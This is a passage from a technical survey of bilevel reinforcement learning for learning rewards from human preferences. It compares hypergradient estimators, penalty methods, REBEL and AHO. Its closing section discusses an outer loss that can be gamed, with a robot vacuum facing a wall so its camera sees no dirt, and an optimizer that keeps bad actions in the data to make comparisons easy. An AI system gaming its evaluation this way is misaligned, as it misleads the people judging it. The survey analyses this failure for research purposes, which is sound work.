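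On BeamRider, the alternating method's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly, while SoBiRL's predicted about 54%, hardly better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the outer loss is a preference loss and SoBiRL is supposed to minimize it more faithfully. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sampling part searches for rewards that lead to better policies.

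A simpler possible reason for the low accuracy is that SoBiRL's reward model is less well fitted. According to slides about the method (Yang, 2025), the alternating method takes many reward steps between rounds of policy training, while SoBiRL takes one. A poorer fit would explain the 54% but not the higher game score, so the reason for SoBiRL's advantage remains unclear.

### Estimating the response when actions hardly vary

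The term $\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)$ compares one action with the average over all actions in the same state. Estimating it from experience requires several trajectories that pass through that state and then take different actions. At a gap of 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the two-action policy takes the lower-valued action only about once in 22,000 tries, so the signal is both tiny and very hard to measure.

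Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for repeated visits. Let $U(s,a)$ be the value of an action for the outer objective. The sampling part averages $U$ times the centred gradient $\nabla Q - \nabla V$, which is a covariance. A covariance stays the same if one centres the other factor instead:

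$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[U\,(\nabla Q - \nabla V)\big] = \mathbb{E}_a\big[(U - \mathbb{E}_a U)\,\nabla Q\big] .$$

The right-hand side needs $\nabla Q$ only for the action the agent took. The average of $U$ is a single number per state, which an ordinary value network can learn.

The new estimator was tested on a grid of 104 cells, where a program placed penalties, at a cost, to steer an agent past a target on the way to the agent's own goal. This is reward design with a trusted score, and the program had access to the agent's policy and value function. With 100 trajectories per outer step, the new estimator did best at all three entropy levels. At the weakest level, SoBiRL got stuck at placing no penalties, as did a method that ignored the agent's response and even a version of HPGD with 10,000 extra simulated trajectories per step. These methods could measure the cost of the penalties but not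 how the agent would respond. A preference-based method with too little entropy could fail in the same way, because it would follow the direct part of the gradient while its estimate of the sampling part was mostly noise.

### Penalties in place of the response

Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the optimal policy. They optimize the reward and a policy together and charge the policy for falling short of the best return. With the value penalty, the problem becomes

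$$\min_{\psi,\pi}\; E(\psi,\pi) + \omega\big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\psi) - J(\pi,\psi)\big] ,$$

where $E$ is the outer loss. For a fixed policy, the penalty's gradient in $\psi$ is $\omega$ times a difference between two discounted sums of reward gradients, one collected by the best policy and one by the current policy. An alternative, the Bellman penalty, uses the error in the equation that links each state's value to the next.

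In the two-action example with a trusted score for action 1, the penalized policy is $\sigma\big((\psi_1-\psi_2)/\tau + 1/(\omega\tau)\big)$. At a tie with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\omega = 10$, it picks action 1 with probability 0.550 instead of 0.5, and the estimated hypergradient is −0.498, compared with an exact value of −0.5. At a gap of 1 with $\tau = 0.1$, the penalized and unpenalized policies' probabilities of picking action 1 differ by 0.00003, so the penalty doesn't restore the lost signal.

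Keeping the policy's shortfall below $\delta$ requires $\omega$ to grow like $1/\delta$ for the value penalty and $1/\sqrt\delta$ for the Bellman penalty, though the two penalties measure shortfall differently. For $\delta = 0.01$, these are 100 and 10, up to constants. The number of outer steps grows in proportion to $\omega$. Shen and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first for bilevel reinforcement learning that provably converges using only first derivatives.

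In *REBEL*, Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) simplify the same value penalty further. They assume that rewards are never negative, so dropping $J(\pi,\psi)$ from the penalty leaves a lower bound on the objective they maximize. This bound is the ordinary reward-fitting objective plus a regularizer they call agent preference, which equals a constant times the return of the current optimal policy.

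That step changes how the penalty behaves. In the full version, the two sums of reward gradients nearly cancel when the policy is close to optimal, and the small difference contains the policy's response. Without the second sum, nothing cancels, and in the two-action example the regularizer lowers $\psi_1$ in proportion to $p$ and $\psi_2$ in proportion to $1-p$, which narrows the gap between them whatever the outer loss is. The regularizer is better regarded as a separate heuristic than as an approximation of the sampling part.

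The regularizer's sign is also unclear. The derivation and the final formula both penalize a high return for the current policy, but the text describes the regularizer as favoring rewards under which that policy earns more. The penalty pushes the agent away from its current behaviour, while the effect described in the text would hold it there. In tests on Walker and Cheetah tasks with three runs and simulated teachers, *REBEL* learned faster than PEBBLE and SURF. The regularizer may well help, but the bilevel argument doesn't explain why.

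### Neural-network policies and fewer samples

The fixed-point formula assumes that the policy can take exactly the form $e^{(Q-V)/\tau}$. A neural network that outputs continuous joint torques may not be able to represent this form. Saxena and colleagues' Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO), from July 2026, extends the formula to such policies. It trains two additional networks to predict the discounted sums of reward gradients and uses the predictions in place of $\nabla Q$ and $\nabla V$.

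The convergence proof makes these main assumptions:

- The trained policy is close to the ideal form, and so is its response to the reward.
- Rewards and the logarithms of action probabilities are bounded, and the functions involved change smoothly.
- The Q-network has a limited error.
- The inner objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.
- Near every reward the algorithm visits, it can follow one optimal policy with an invertible Hessian. Other optimal policies may exist.

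AHO never computes a Hessian, but its guarantee still requires a Hessian to be invertible. The bound on log-probabilities also rules out nearly deterministic policies.

Under these assumptions, AHO brings the average squared hypergradient down to $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon$ outer steps and $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithms. More data doesn't remove the remaining error, which comes from the limits of the policy and Q-networks. The best earlier method, a penalty method by Gaur and colleagues, needed $1/\epsilon^3$ samples. The penalty method's estimate has a squared bias of $\sigma^2$ and a sampling error of $1/(\sigma^2 B)$ with batches of size $B$, where a smaller $\sigma$ corresponds to a stronger penalty. Getting both below $\epsilon$ requires batches of size $1/\epsilon^2$. AHO's sampling error is $1/B$, so batches of size $1/\epsilon$ are enough. AHO also doesn't need the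 penalty method's Polyak–Łojasiewicz assumption on the outer problem.

The preference experiments used the Walker and Cheetah robots, with 500 comparisons per run, each labelled by a script that always preferred the segment with the higher true return. Each method had five runs of 500,000 steps, and AHO achieved higher returns than Gaur and colleagues' method on both tasks. Saxena and colleagues left out PARL because the Hessian of a policy network with 2.6 million parameters has about seven trillion entries. Conjugate gradient would avoid storing it, but they argue that the repeated Hessian-vector products would still require far more computation per outer step than AHO does.

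Two settings suggest that the program does not follow the theory exactly. The 500 comparisons arrived about 20 at a time, every 20,000 steps, while the reward updates used batches of 128. Most batches must therefore have included comparisons from earlier policies, but the formula requires trajectories from the current one. Human answers are too scarce to discard after each update, so any practical version will face this problem.

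The temperature was 100, which multiplies the sampling part by 0.01. An optimal policy at that temperature would be close to random, since a Q-value higher by 5 would make an action only 5% more likely. The temperature is listed among the settings specific to AHO, so it may serve mainly as a small weight on the sampling part. As with PARL, the most informative missing test is a run without that part. A comparison with PEBBLE would also help, because beating another bilevel method doesn't show that the bilevel approach was needed.

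### A reward learned from data alone

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, learn a reward using only examples of good outputs $y$ for inputs $x$, without preferences. The inner loop trains a model by policy gradient to produce outputs $\hat y$ with a high reward $r_\psi(\hat y, y)$ plus an entropy bonus. The outer loop adjusts the reward to maximize the likelihood of the examples under the trained model. Since the examples are fixed, the outer loss involves no sampling, and the reward affects it only through the model's parameters.

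The one-dimensional case has a short solution. Let the data have noise variance $\sigma^2$, let the model predict a normal distribution with variance $b$, and let the reward be $-u(\hat y - y)^2$. The inner loop chooses $b$ to maximize $-ub + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\log b$, which gives $b = \tau/(2u)$. The likelihood is highest when $b = \sigma^2$, so the best reward has

$$u = \frac{\tau}{2\sigma^2} .$$

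The penalty on errors should be weaker when the data are noisier. In a synthetic test with a neural network, implicit differentiation with conjugate gradient moved $u$ close to this value over 100 outer steps.

On real data, the results depend on the measure. Benechehab and colleagues trained models to predict the next state of a simulated cheetah from recorded movements. On the simplest of three datasets, the model trained with the learned reward had a mean squared error of 1.90, against 4.25 for ordinary maximum likelihood. But its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 2.08 against 0.47. Maximum likelihood has an advantage on this second measure because it directly optimizes the likelihood, which is the outer objective. Most of the learned reward's gain in squared error comes from using squared distance as the reward, since the plain version with $u = 1$ already reached 1.99.

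In two classification tests, a reward based on the formula raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0% on credit defaults and from 48.6% to 52.4% on poker hands. Those runs estimated the variance from the data, without a hypergradient. Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that their form of reward is restrictive and that they have tested it mostly on tabular data. So far the method only chooses the scale of a distance and does not learn what people want.

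### Wrong labels and an outer loss that can be gamed

An exact hypergradient follows the outer loss more closely, including any mistakes in it. If people answer at random often enough that 40% of their answers are wrong, fitting the reward to many such answers in the two-action example gives a gap of 0.41 in the right direction, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the agent still picks the better action 98% of the time. But if the worse action looks better on video, so that 60% of the answers favor it, the gap is the same size in the wrong direction, and the agent picks the better action only 2% of the time. Including the sampling part makes the agent less decisive, but it still favors the wrong action, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this.

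The preference experiments described here provide little evidence about such bias, because their teachers were simulated from the true reward. Some teachers made mistakes, but none consistently preferred something that only looked good.

The outer loss can also reward the wrong behaviour even when people label honestly. *REBEL* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that detects dirt only through its camera and drives up to a wall so that no dirt is in view. If the people comparing its behaviour saw only the camera's pictures, they would sincerely prefer the robot facing the wall. A bilevel method would then search for rewards that train the robot to face the wall.

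The sampling part can also lower the loss by changing which behaviour people have to compare. In the two-action example, it did so by keeping bad actions in the data, which made the comparisons easy. Measuring the outer loss on a fixed set of comparisons, as in Jia's method for language models, prevents this. But a fixed set can't cover behaviour that the agent discovers later, and that is the behaviour a learned reward is most likely to get wrong. A trusted score of the agent's own behaviour would avoid both problems, though if such a score exists, one can often train on it directly.
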